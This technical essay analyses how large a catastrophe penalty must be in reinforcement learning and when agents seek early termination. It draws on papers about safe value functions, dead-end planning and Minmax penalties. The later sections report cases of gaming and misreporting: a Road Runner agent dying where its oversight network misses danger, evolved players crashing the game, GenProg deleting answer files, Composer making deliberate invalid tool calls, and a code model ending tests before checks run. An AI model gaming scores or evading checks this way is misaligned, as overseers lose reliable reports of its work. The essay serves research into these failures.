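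#### Does a doomed agent still lose points?

The lemma's penalty is large enough, but a smaller one may also work. The lemma assumes that the doomed agent receives the best possible reward until it fails, while the safe agent receives the worst possible reward forever.

Suppose the delivery robot is 100 steps from its goal and can drive onto a steep ramp, where it will roll until it hits a wall. At γ = 0.99, delivering is worth −63.4. The break-even penalty for hitting the wall depends on whether the robot keeps losing points on the way down:

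| Time on the ramp | No step penalty on the ramp | 1 point per step on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| 10 steps | 70.1 | 59.5 |
| 50 steps | 104.8 | 39.5 |
| 100 steps | 173.2 | 0 |

If the step penalty stops on the ramp, a longer roll makes crashing more attractive. Designers who penalise motor effort should watch for this, because a robot rolling downhill with its motor off incurs no such penalty. If the step penalty continues on the ramp, a longer roll makes crashing less attractive. After 100 steps there, the robot has lost as much as it would have by delivering, so any crash penalty is enough to deter it.

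#### Testing the penalty on simulated robots

Thomas, Luo and Ma built their bound into an algorithm called SMBPO. It learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to simulate a short way ahead, 10 steps in the experiments. The algorithm calculates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.

They tested it on a one-legged hopper, a running robot called the half-cheetah, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each robot earned rewards for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. An episode ended if the half-cheetah's head touched the ground or one of the others fell over. They removed the alive bonus that the hopper, ant and humanoid tasks usually include, so that the reward wouldn't already discourage falling.

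Compared with four earlier safety methods that don't learn a model, SMBPO achieved similar or better returns with a fraction of the failures. With C = 0, the underlying algorithm learned about as efficiently as SMBPO but failed more often. Larger hand-set values of C led to fewer failures and slower learning.

This supports using a penalty, but it doesn't directly test termination-seeking. Even with C = 0, a robot that could move forward well had a reason to stay upright, because falling would forfeit its later rewards. Many of the extra failures may have come from fast, risky movement or ordinary trial and error.

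Another version had C = 0 but restored the alive bonus. Thomas and colleagues plot its results without discussing them separately. In theory, if failure is the only way an episode can end, an alive bonus of b points leads to the same best policy as a penalty of C = b, because both make a step before failure worth b points more relative to a step after it. The bonus must therefore satisfy the same inequality as C. A fixed bonus may be too small for some tasks, whereas SMBPO adjusts C to the rewards it observes.

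That adjustment can make the penalty too small early in training. If a robot has received only rewards between −0.2 and 0, the formula gives a C of about 0.22, equivalent to a one-off penalty of 22. The robot may then reach a state where safe actions lose 1 point per step, and the penalty will be too small until the algorithm updates it. The later algorithm in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) has the same problem, because it adopts the bound and also calculates C from observed rewards.

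### When is a finite penalty enough?

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result based on the best safe policy. It again assumes that outcomes are certain and that there is a limit H on how long failure can take once the agent can no longer avoid it. Theorem 2 shows that there is then a finite threshold P* such that, at any penalty above it, the best policy avoids failure from every state where that is possible and does the original task as well as any safe policy can.

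A penalty P far above the threshold does not change which policy is best. A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so its return is the same whether P is 200 or 2 million. Raising P lowers only the returns of policies that fail. If the robot's shortest safe route is best at a penalty of 200, it is still best at 2 million.

The limit on H is essential because discounting could make any penalty negligible if an agent could postpone an inevitable failure indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 1,000 steps shrinks a penalty's discounted value by a factor of about 23,000.

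Massiani and colleagues give formulas for continuous time and for separate steps. The continuous version is simpler:

P* = (Rτ − V)e^(H/τ) − Rτ.

- **τ** is the agent's horizon, which measures how far ahead rewards still matter. It corresponds to a discount factor of γ = e^(−1/τ), so γ = 0.99 means a horizon of about 100 steps.
- **V** is the value of the worst safe state, assuming that the agent behaves as well as it safely can from there. The more it still has to lose, the larger the threshold.
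- **R** is the highest reward per unit of time that the agent can receive in an irrecoverable state. Receiving it forever would be worth Rτ.
- **H** is the longest time from entering an irrecoverable state to failing. The factor e^(H/τ) compensates for the discounting of the penalty over that time.

The formula comes from the same kind of comparison as the lemma. A doomed agent gets at most Rτ(1 − e^(−H/τ)) before it fails, and the penalty then subtracts Pe^(−H/τ). Setting the total equal to V and solving for P gives the threshold. The discrete-time version has an extra term for the reward on the step where the agent leaves safety.

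The exponential factor can make the threshold very large when failure takes much longer than the agent's horizon. But the factor disappears if the agent loses c points per unit of time while doomed and would lose points at the same rate forever in the worst safe state. Then R = −c and V = −cτ, so the bracket is zero and the threshold is cτ, however long the failure takes. Delay raises the threshold only if a doomed agent can do better before failure than an agent in the worst safe state.

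#### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can stay without losing anything. If it instead drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per unit of time until it hits the ground and breaks.

In this example the formula gives the exact threshold, whereas in general the true threshold may be lower. If the robot starts at the near edge and needs 5 units of time to cross the shelf, the thresholds are:

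| Horizon τ | Fall lasts 1 unit | Fall lasts 3 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 403 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 39 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 8.8 |
| No discounting | 6 | 8 |

Without discounting, the threshold is the 5 points lost by crossing the shelf plus the 1 or 3 points gained by falling. With a horizon of 0.5, the long fall lasts six times the horizon, and the threshold rises to 403. A longer horizon gives more weight to the penalty at the bottom, which lowers the threshold, but also to the points lost by crossing, which raises it. For the short fall, the threshold is therefore lowest at an intermediate horizon.

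#### How the other rewards change the threshold

The threshold also depends on the rewards for the task itself. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simulated satellite with a thruster that can push it towards or away from a planet. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. With a discount factor of 0.6, they compared three reward functions:

- If the satellite gets 1 point at its target position with no radial speed and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero is enough.
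- If it gets 1 point whenever it is near the target distance, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be about 111. A satellite moving too fast to avoid failure can still collect points as it passes through.
- If it loses 1 point at high speed and up to 1 more for using its thruster, the penalty has to be about 136.

The last case most resembles the delivery robot's. Losing 2 points at every step forever would add up to 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 points, so a penalty just above 5 would deter an immediate crash. The actual threshold is about 27 times higher because a doomed satellite can drift for several steps before it fails. Discounting reduces a penalty of 136 to 6.3 points after six steps and 3.8 after seven.

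When one bad event makes another inevitable, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earlier one. In the ramp example with no step penalty, if the robot rolls for 50 steps, the penalty must be 104.8 at the wall but only 63.4 at the top of the ramp. But the designer has to know that the ramp is irrecoverable, which is often harder to recognise than a crash.

The theorem applies to exact values, while most modern agents estimate values with a neural network. Updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for similar states, so a large penalty for failure can make the estimates for nearby safe states too low. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case.

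### Agents that act partly at random

Many algorithms help an agent explore by rewarding it for varying its actions, with the size of this reward set by a temperature, α. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) shows that no finite penalty makes such an agent completely safe, because it always gives every action some probability. However, if the penalty is above a finite threshold, the agent's most likely action is safe in every state from which failure is avoidable. A designer can therefore train the agent with randomness and then have it always take its most likely action.

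The threshold rises with the temperature α. If the value of crashing, including the reward for variety, is Δ points lower than the value of driving on, the agent chooses to crash e^(−Δ/α) times as often as it chooses to drive on. With Δ = 10, it crashes about once for every 22,000 times it drives on if α = 1, and about once for every seven if α = 5. SMBPO uses an algorithm of this kind, so Lemma 3.1 doesn't strictly guarantee the safety of the robots that Thomas and colleagues trained.

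Very large penalties can also make learning harder, because, as *CSPO* (2026) notes, they can make training updates noisier and the agent too cautious.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) shows both extremes in a simulated agent that moves around a grid and dies if its energy runs out. When death carried no penalty and the agent's choices were fairly random, it rated being nearly dead above having full energy. With a penalty of 100, it no longer sought death and still explored. With a penalty of 1,382, it survived far longer but kept to a much smaller part of the grid, and its behaviour became almost completely predictable when its energy was low.

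## What if the catastrophe cannot be avoided for certain?

A penalty of 101 deters the delivery robot from crashing only if careful driving always gets it to the goal. Suppose instead that the robot drives its 100 steps, losing 1 point on each, and then arrives with probability q or crashes anyway. Without discounting, setting out has an expected return of −100 − (1 − q)P, while crashing at once returns −P. Setting out is better only when

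P > 100/q.

The robot loses the 100 points on every attempt but escapes the penalty on only a fraction q of them, so the penalty has to be larger:

| Chance of arriving | No discounting | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 63.4 |
| 0.9 | 111 | 65.8 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 77.6 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 94.5 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 99.4 |

With discounting, the threshold stays below c/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. Even a drive with no chance of arriving postpones the crash by 100 steps, which reduces the discounted penalty by almost two-thirds. A robot with a 1% chance of arriving and a penalty of 150 should therefore set out, mainly to delay the crash.

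The timing of the risk also matters. If the robot has a 1% chance of crashing on each step, it arrives 36.6% of the time. Crashes cut many drives short, so the average drive loses only 63.4 points, and the undiscounted threshold is 63.4/0.366, or about 173. The formula 100/q would give 273 because it assumes that every drive loses the full 100 points.

The same reasoning applies to a choice between two routes. Without discounting, the safer route is better if P is greater than its extra step penalties divided by the reduction in the chance of a crash. Suppose a shortcut takes 60 steps and ends in a crash 10% of the time, while the normal route takes 100 steps and is safe. The robot should take the shortcut unless P is above 40/0.1 = 400. A penalty of 101 stops it from crashing deliberately but not from taking the risky shortcut. If the extra 40 steps only cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the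 threshold would be 40,000.

In Russell and Norvig's grid, it takes a much smaller penalty for failure to stop the agent from failing deliberately than to stop it from taking avoidable risks. The rewards at the two exits differ by 2 points, and the penalty per step varies. Dividing 2 by the step penalty converts this gap to the robot's units, where each step loses 1 point. Once the gap is about 4.7, heading for the bad exit is no longer the best move from any square, but the agent still takes some avoidable risks until the gap reaches about 90.

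Massiani and colleagues proved that when the agent can always stay safe, a penalty far above the threshold does no harm, because a safe agent never incurs it. But if accidents can happen under any policy, raising the penalty justifies longer detours for smaller reductions in risk, until the best policy is the one with the lowest possible chance of failure.

### Hastening a failure that is certain

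Suppose the robot is already rolling down a ramp and can't stop, but it can steer into a nearby wall instead of rolling to the bottom. Failing now loses P points. Failing one step later loses c + γP. The robot should hasten the crash whenever P is less than c + γP, that is, when

P < c/(1 − γ).

With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 100. If the penalty P is above that, the robot should delay the crash for as long as it can. Without discounting, crashing now loses P and crashing one step later loses c + P, so the robot should crash as soon as it can, however large the finite penalty. If P is a million, for example, crashing now loses 1,000,000 points and crashing one step later loses 1,000,001.

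A designer may not mind, since the crash happens either way. But the delay is valuable if somebody could step in. Suppose that on each step a bystander has a 1% chance of catching the robot, and that a catch ends the episode with no further loss. Without discounting, waiting one step loses 1 + 0.99P on average, so waiting is better if P is above 100. The chance of rescue has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.99. If the rescued robot still has to drive 50 steps to its goal, the threshold rises to 150.

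The robot would also have to learn that rescue is possible, which it has little chance of doing if it always steers into the nearest wall.

### A price for giving up

Automated planning has a version of this problem. In the field's standard model, the stochastic shortest path problem, actions have uncertain results and the best policy is the one that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost. The model assumes that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) drops that assumption. A dead end is a state from which the agent can't reach the goal, so its costs continue forever. If every policy might lead to a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected cost, and expected cost can't be used to rank them.

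One repair is to give the agent a finite penalty P for entering a dead end and end the episode there. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone with an expensive ticket to a concert in another city who remembers it only on the day. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time. An ordinary flight with a layover is much cheaper, but the person might miss the connection. Missing the concert wastes only the price of the ticket, so the ordinary flight is the rational choice.

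This repair has an odd consequence. Suppose a state has only one action, which costs ε(P + 1) and leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost of the state is

ε(P + 1) + (1 − ε)P = P + ε.

The state therefore has a higher cost than a dead end, even though the goal can still be reached from it. Kolobov and colleagues point out that raising the penalty P doesn't help, because the state's cost is always P + ε.

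The example depends on an action whose reward becomes more negative as the penalty grows. If ε is 0.01, the action's reward is −1.01 when P is 100 and −100.01 when P is 10,000. If the reward were −1.01 whatever the penalty, the state would be better than a dead end for any P above 101. The example therefore shows that no single penalty works for every task, though any particular task may still have a large enough one.

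To remove the oddity, Kolobov and colleagues let the agent give up. Whenever the expected cost of reaching the goal from a state is P or more, the agent incurs a penalty of P and the process stops, so no state has an expected cost above P. They prove that this is equivalent to an ordinary shortest path problem in which every state has one extra action that leads straight to the goal at a cost of P. Standard algorithms then only need to cap a state's cost at P each time they update it.

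The extra action is equivalent to the delivery robot's crash, since it is available everywhere, has a fixed penalty P and stops all further penalties. This makes sense for the concert, where staying at home does no damage and P measures how much the concert is worth. But if P is the penalty for wrecking a robot, the best policy wrecks the robot whenever finishing would bring a larger total penalty.

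### Safety first, then cost

For some failures, no finite penalty seems right. Kolobov and colleagues use the example of climbing Mount Everest, where a dead end may mean death. They treat the penalty as infinite and rank policies in two stages. A policy with a higher probability of reaching the goal is always better. If two policies tie, the better one has the lower expected cost, counting only the runs that reach the goal.

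Their algorithm first finds the highest possible chance of success from each state and discards any action that falls short of it. It then calculates costs using each outcome's probability among successful runs. Suppose an action is equally likely to take the robot into either of two corridors, and the robot reaches its goal 90% of the time from the first and 30% of the time from the second. Three-quarters of the successful runs go through the first corridor, so the two outcomes get weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

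Under this criterion, the delivery robot should never crash deliberately while it has any chance of arriving, even one in a million. It also has no reason to hasten an unavoidable crash, because all policies score equally once it can no longer reach the goal.

A large finite penalty can come close to the same result as an infinite one. Theorem 7 of Kolobov and colleagues states that above some finite threshold, the two penalties have exactly the same best policies. Below it, policies can rank equally despite large differences in risk. In one example, a safe action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while a risky one costs 1 and reaches it half the time. At a penalty of 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so an algorithm could choose either.

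Kolobov and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose the penalty, but found a suitable value easy to guess. On 21 problems from two planning competitions, a penalty of 500 always gave a policy that was best under both criteria. The finite-penalty version was at least ten times faster to solve than the infinite-penalty version.

Theorem 7 is right about the chance of success, but it is wrong about ties. Suppose the robot has two routes, each with a 50% chance of a crash:

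- On the first, a crash comes after 1 step and a successful delivery takes 10.
- On the second, the robot crashes or arrives after 8 steps.

The second route is shorter among successful deliveries, but with a finite penalty the steps of failed runs still count. Over all runs, the first route averages 5.5 steps and the second averages 8. Each route also loses an average of P/2 to the penalty, so the first is better at every finite P above the threshold. However large the finite penalty, a route that fails early has an advantage over an equally risky one that fails late.

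*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a later criterion, Minimum Cost Given Maximum Probability, that also puts the chance of success first but then counts the costs of failed runs up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. A very large finite penalty produces the same ranking.

If the penalty for failure is small, the cost saved by failing early can outweigh the higher risk of failure. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) calls this a failure-seeking bias. In its example, a safe route always costs 20. A risky route succeeds 40% of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails at a cost of 5 plus a penalty of 10. Its expected cost is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19, so it ranks above the safe route even though it is riskier and costs more when it succeeds. A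 penalty above about 11.7 reverses the ranking.

Roche and colleagues also object to putting safety strictly first, because a planner may reject a very efficient route for a negligible gain in safety. They propose that the user choose a minimum chance of success and the planner minimise the average cost of successful runs. This would give the delivery robot a new reason to crash. Suppose it normally needs 100 steps, but 10% of the time it finds a corridor blocked and needs 300. If it always delivers, it averages 120 steps. If the user accepts a 90% success rate, the robot can crash whenever the corridor is blocked, and its successful runs average 100 steps. Kolobov and colleagues' infinite penalty would rule this out, because each crash lowers the chance of success.

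These planners know the probabilities in advance. De Mari Pereira and de Barros (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, adapt the approach to agents that have to learn. They warn that dead ends may keep undiscounted learning from settling on an answer, and that discounting can make an agent reach the goal inefficiently. Their two algorithms, one of which uses a finite penalty, reliably reached the goal in tests on grids and planning problems.

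### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues derived a penalty large enough for a whole task, including one with uncertain outcomes. Their formula is

(r_max − r_min) × D/C.

This is their formula for certain outcomes, divided by C. D, which they call the diameter of the task, is now the longest expected time to the end of an episode. C, the task's controllability, is the smallest nonzero difference that switching policies can make to the chance of an unsafe ending. The definition of C compares only policies that always take the same action in the same state, because policies that choose actions at random could make the difference arbitrarily small.

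The formula applies to the worst possible case the rule for choosing between two routes. Switching to a riskier policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min) × D in other rewards, and it adds at least C to the chance of failure. If outcomes are certain, each policy either fails or doesn't, so C is 1. If the agent can change its risk by only 1 percentage point, C is 0.01 and the penalty is 100 times larger.

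For example, in a chain of four states, the agent begins next to an unsafe state and can reach the goal in two steps through a halfway state. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a move into the unsafe state, which gives r. The safe route returns −2, so the agent should avoid the unsafe state only if r is below −2. The formula gives the same threshold, with D = 2, C = 1 and rewards between −1 and 0.

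Now suppose the step from the halfway state slips into the unsafe state half the time. The return from heading for the goal is −1 − 0.5 + 0.5r, which is greater than r only if r is below −3. C is now 0.5, so the formula gives −4. If the agent slips 90% of the time, the true threshold is −11 and the formula gives −20. In both cases, the formula's penalty is larger than necessary.

These are further exceptions to the original claim that any smaller penalty is unsafe, and later versions changed that claim. A 2024 poster by Nangue Tasse and colleagues defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that makes the best policies safe whatever the other rewards are, and uses D and C only to bound it. It also states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large task. The abstract of Nangue Tasse and colleagues' 2026 paper presents the learning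 algorithm without claiming an exact threshold.

#### Learning the penalty

The algorithm sets its penalty from the range of the agent's value estimates, so it can account for risk without calculating C. Suppose the delivery robot has a 50% chance of arriving and keeps driving while it learns. Its first estimate for the starting state is −100, so the penalty becomes 100. Half the runs now incur that penalty, which lowers the estimate to −150 and raises the penalty to 150. The penalty next rises to 175 and keeps approaching the threshold, 100/q = 200.

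If the robot learns to crash first, however, the penalty P can stop growing even if it is far too small. The starting state is then worth −P and the highest value is 0, so the difference is just P. A reward for reaching the goal would help. If some state near the goal were worth 49, the difference would be P + 49, and the penalty would keep rising until crashing was no longer the best choice.

In experiments, the algorithm adjusted to risk. One test used a grid where the agent started next to lava and its moves could slip. When moves never slipped, the algorithm learned a relatively small penalty and the agent took a short route. As slips became more common, the learned penalty grew and the agent took a longer route away from the lava. It still failed more often, which was inevitable from that starting square.

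Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested the algorithm in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with hazards. In a task with a single pillar, replacing some of the robot's actions with random ones had little effect on its failures or returns. The earlier comparison with three standard methods used a harder Safety Gym task with several hazards. Robots trained with the standard methods had short episodes, which supports the view that they took risky shortcuts.

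They acknowledge that their method makes agents very cautious because it treats every unsafe ending as equally bad, so breaking a vase would carry the same penalty as hitting a baby. They suggest giving less serious failures a fraction of the full penalty, but an agent could then have a reason to cause one of those failures just to end the episode.

### Choosing a level of risk

A designer may accept some risk in return for better performance. Massiani and colleagues use a small example to show that no penalty can reliably produce a chosen level of risk above zero.

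An agent chooses once between staying safe, which earns nothing, and failing, which earns 1 point. The point arrives one step later and the penalty P one step after that. The discount factor is 0.1, so the point is worth 0.1 and the penalty 0.01P. If the agent chooses to fail with probability θ, its expected return is

0.1θ − 0.01θP = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1P).

The designer wants the discounted risk of failure, 0.1θ, to be at most 0.01. The best policy within that limit fails 10% of the time. But the return is highest when the agent always fails if P is below 10, and when it never fails if P is above 10. If P is exactly 10, the return is 0 for every value of θ, so failing 10% of the time is optimal, but so is failing every time.

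The robot's shortcut has the same problem. It saves 40 steps and has a 10% risk of a crash, so the threshold for the crash penalty is 400. A designer who accepts a 5% risk would want the robot to take the shortcut on half its runs. But the robot should always take the shortcut if the penalty is 399, for a risk of 10%, and never take it if the penalty is 401.

A penalty can lead the agent to choose an intermediate risk if a suitable route exists. Suppose a third route saves 30 steps and has a 5% risk. It is the best of the three when P is between 200 and 600. If it saved only 15 steps, it would beat the safe route only when P is below 300 and the shortcut only when P is above 500, so no penalty would make it the best.

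For tasks where the agent can't be sure of avoiding failure, Massiani and colleagues recommend constraining the risk of failure directly. They expect a penalty would make the agent perform worse at its original task.

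## How can an agent end the episode without paying the penalty?

A catastrophe penalty deters only the endings it applies to. Suppose the delivery robot can end the episode without a penalty by driving out of an open door 10 steps from its starting point. Leaving returns −10, delivering returns −100 and crashing returns −P. The robot should crash if P is below 10 and leave if P is above 10, so no value of P makes delivering the best choice.

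The designer must also penalize leaving. At the starting point, that penalty must exceed 90. A robot at the doorway may be up to 110 steps from its goal, so the penalty there may have to exceed 110. The agent will choose whichever reachable ending loses it the least reward, so every ending needs a large enough penalty of its own.

A designer who can't list every exit could apply the penalty P to any ending except a completed delivery. That includes leaving through the door, but the rule fails if the training program never registers an ending or records something else as a delivery.

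In *Yet another Reward Hack*, the developer Laborde describes a combat game in which a trained fighter that is ahead on score ends the match by beheading itself. The fighter officially loses but still collects its reward, because Laborde hadn't predicted this ending. The post mentions no per-step cost, so the fighter was probably securing a reward rather than escaping a penalty.

### Escaping costs and collecting rewards

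The two motives call for different penalties. If crashing brings the robot B points afterwards, it returns B − P, while carrying on returns G − nc. Crashing is better when

P < B + nc − G.

If an agent has 100 steps left at a reward of −1 each, no goal reward, and 30 points to collect after a crash, the crash penalty must exceed 130 to make crashing worse than continuing. Without the negative step rewards, the penalty would still have to exceed 30.

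In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) took B into account when choosing their penalty. They wanted agents to learn three Atari games without ever causing a catastrophe, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. In their main method, a person watched the agent for about 4.5 hours, blocked each catastrophic action and penalized the agent for trying it. A neural network trained on the person's decisions then took over. For comparison, they trained other agents that received the penalty but were no longer blocked after the initial period.

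In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was well above the largest total discounted reward an agent could earn in an episode, estimated from the best scores of agents without oversight. No reward after a catastrophe could then make up for the penalty.

This rule accounts for B but not for the negative rewards an agent avoids by ending the episode. The delivery robot's best possible return is −100, so any positive penalty would satisfy the rule, but only a penalty above 100 would deter a crash. In Pong the penalty was large enough to account for both, because it exceeded the best score by 46 and a player who carries on can lose at most 21 points in a game.

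The game Road Runner shows why B matters. Agents learn to die at a precise moment that sends them back through part of Level 1, where they earn more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* describes a similar trick in Q*bert. The agent jumps off a platform, an enemy follows it down, and the agent gets enough points for killing the enemy to earn back the lost life. Neither agent is escaping negative per-step rewards, so making those rewards less negative wouldn't help.

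The Road Runner agent also found a gap in its supervision. An early version of the blocking network kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer, the Coyote, killed it. The network presumably failed to detect the danger because the corner looked unlike its training examples, and the agent received no penalty for deaths the network didn't detect. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the network, which cut the average rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001.

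### Large penalties that didn't prevent catastrophes

The agents that received penalties without being blocked caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, which caused more than 10,000 in each game. But the penalized agents' catastrophe rate never seemed to approach zero.

In Road Runner, the penalised agent sometimes got stuck for a while with a policy that made it die quickly. This probably wasn't termination-seeking, because each death lost the agent more reward than it could earn in a whole episode, and Saunders and colleagues mention no per-step penalty that dying would have avoided. They don't explain why the agent got stuck.

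They did investigate the persistent catastrophes in Pong, by counting how often a blocked agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone:

| How the agent chose its actions | Attempts per episode while learning | Attempts per episode with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns from new experience. An agent that avoids the zone no longer experiences the penalty, and making the penalty larger wouldn't change that. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

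In Space Invaders, the problem was instead that the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, a common way to keep training stable, so the penalty could never exceed the total return. The same clipping would make any crash penalty ineffective for the delivery robot. A crash penalty of 1,000 would become 1, while the 100 step penalties of 1 point would stay the same, so crashing would return −1 and delivering −100. Saunders and colleagues point to a modified algorithm that might remove the need for clipping, but warn that deep reinforcement learning won't always easily handle such extreme rewards.

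### Running out of time

An agent can use a time limit to avoid further penalties if the training program treats the limit as a real ending or discards the run. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, the limit is 60 steps, reaching it adds no penalty, and the program assumes that nothing follows. Driving in circles until the limit loses 60 points, which is better than the 100 the robot would lose by completing a delivery if it had time.

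Language models have a similar limit on the length of their answers. Designers often give cut-off answers a low score, but *DAPO* (2025), a system for training language models, points out that this can penalise sound reasoning merely for being long. Excluding cut-off answers from the training updates made DAPO's training much more stable and improved performance.

The drawback is that leaving an answer out has the same direct effect as scoring it exactly average, since training neither encourages nor discourages it. A model heading for a wrong answer then does better by never finishing. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that, under one version of this filtering, the share of cut-off answers went up while accuracy on the finished ones kept rising.

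Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EasyPPO* why this can happen with PPO. The algorithm trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and reinforces answers whose reward is higher than predicted. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems, cutting off answers at 32,768 tokens. When they excluded cut-off answers from training for both the model and the critic, the share of answers cut off approached 100%. The scores of finished answers kept improving, but the overall reward stayed low.

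Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem. Sixty start well and would be correct 80% of the time if finished, while the other 40 start badly and would be correct 20% of the time. If the model finishes them all, 56 are correct. If it lets the 40 bad ones run to the limit, only 48 are correct, but they make up 80% of the answers it finishes. Zhou and colleagues prove that training on finished answers alone maximises the average reward of those answers, provided the critic is accurate and each answer is treated as a single action. Such training therefore favours the second pattern, even though it produces fewer correct answers.

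Their remedy is to leave cut-off answers out of the model's updates but keep them in the critic's training. In the example, if cut-off answers score 0, the critic learns to predict 0.48 instead of 0.80. Finished answers then beat the prediction by 0.32 on average, so training makes finishing more likely. This arrangement gave the highest overall reward of the three they compared, although cut-off answers still surged around step 160. With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly.

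These results don't show that the models selectively abandoned their worst attempts, because answers may also get longer for other reasons once training stops discouraging cut-off ones. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on models that write code, answers lengthened faster when training ignored more of the cut-off ones, and ignoring 30% had almost as much effect as ignoring all of them.

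Whether penalising cut-off answers does more harm than good seems to depend on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) raised the limit in stages while training a model on mathematics. Leaving cut-off answers out of training, instead of penalising them, helped in earlier stages. In the last stage, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the model did better and wrote more concise answers when cut-off answers were penalised. A generous limit probably cuts off fewer sound answers, so the penalty does less damage.

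### Crashing the program

If a run crashes the software that keeps score, the agent may never receive its penalty. Salge, Lipski and colleagues saw this when they evolved computer players to look for flaws in the strategy game Rise of Atlantis (*Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, 2008). In each generation, their program matched players at random and deleted the loser of each match until 32 of the 128 players remained. The survivors then produced the next generation, with some mutations.

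Several players evolved ways to crash the game. This was an advantage, presumably because a crashed match had no loser to delete. One method took several steps:

1. The player stopped feeding a hero, which made the hero worse at every task, including recruitment.
2. The weakened hero recruited a troop of zero people.
3. When a member of this troop "died", the count went from 0 to −1. The game removed troops only when the count reached exactly 0, so this one survived.
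4. The troop could no longer die. It produced food and gold every turn, and it crashed the game when it took part in a battle.

These players were escaping deletion rather than a penalty per turn. Salge and colleagues note that human testers would instinctively avoid several of these steps, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the fault.

A harsher penalty for losing would only have made crashing the game more attractive. The delivery robot has the same problem if accidents can happen. If its drive has a 10% chance of ending in a crash with penalty P, setting out returns −100 − 0.1P on average, while the free door still returns −10. Raising P from 100 to 1,000 increases the advantage of leaving from 100 points to 190.

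Sometimes the crash brings a reward. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, describes a 1997 student contest at five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match, while the player's own program kept running.

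An agent can also stop the costs without ending the run. Lehman and colleagues describe experiments with GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them. The researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, to prevent endless computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time. Simulated humanoids that lie on the ground to save effort avoid costs in the same way.

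#### Failures that training discards

An agent can avoid a penalty without crashing any software if training discards its failed attempts. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on interactions with real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers responded by counting invalid calls as failures.

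This case is close to termination-seeking, although Composer was avoiding a bad score rather than a per-step penalty. The designers penalized failure, and the model found an outcome that the penalty didn't cover. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often this happened or how they established that the broken calls were deliberate, but their explanation fits the incentive well.

### Declaring the task finished

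Penalizing every ending except success gives an agent an incentive to fake success. GenProg did this when researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used it to repair a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

In another experiment, GenProg scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the scoring function gave perfect marks to every program in that generation.

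Language models that write code can exploit a similar weakness. In the training set-up of *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a model's solution can end the test program before any check runs, and the program then reports success. The model's instructions described this loophole, so the set-up can't show how often a model would find it unaided.

All these shortcuts earn the agent a reward for success. If there were step penalties, they would also let the agent avoid the remaining ones. If the delivery robot can report an arrival as soon as the episode starts, a false report gives it a return of G, compared with G − 100 for a real delivery. A larger reward for success doesn't help, because the robot receives it either way.

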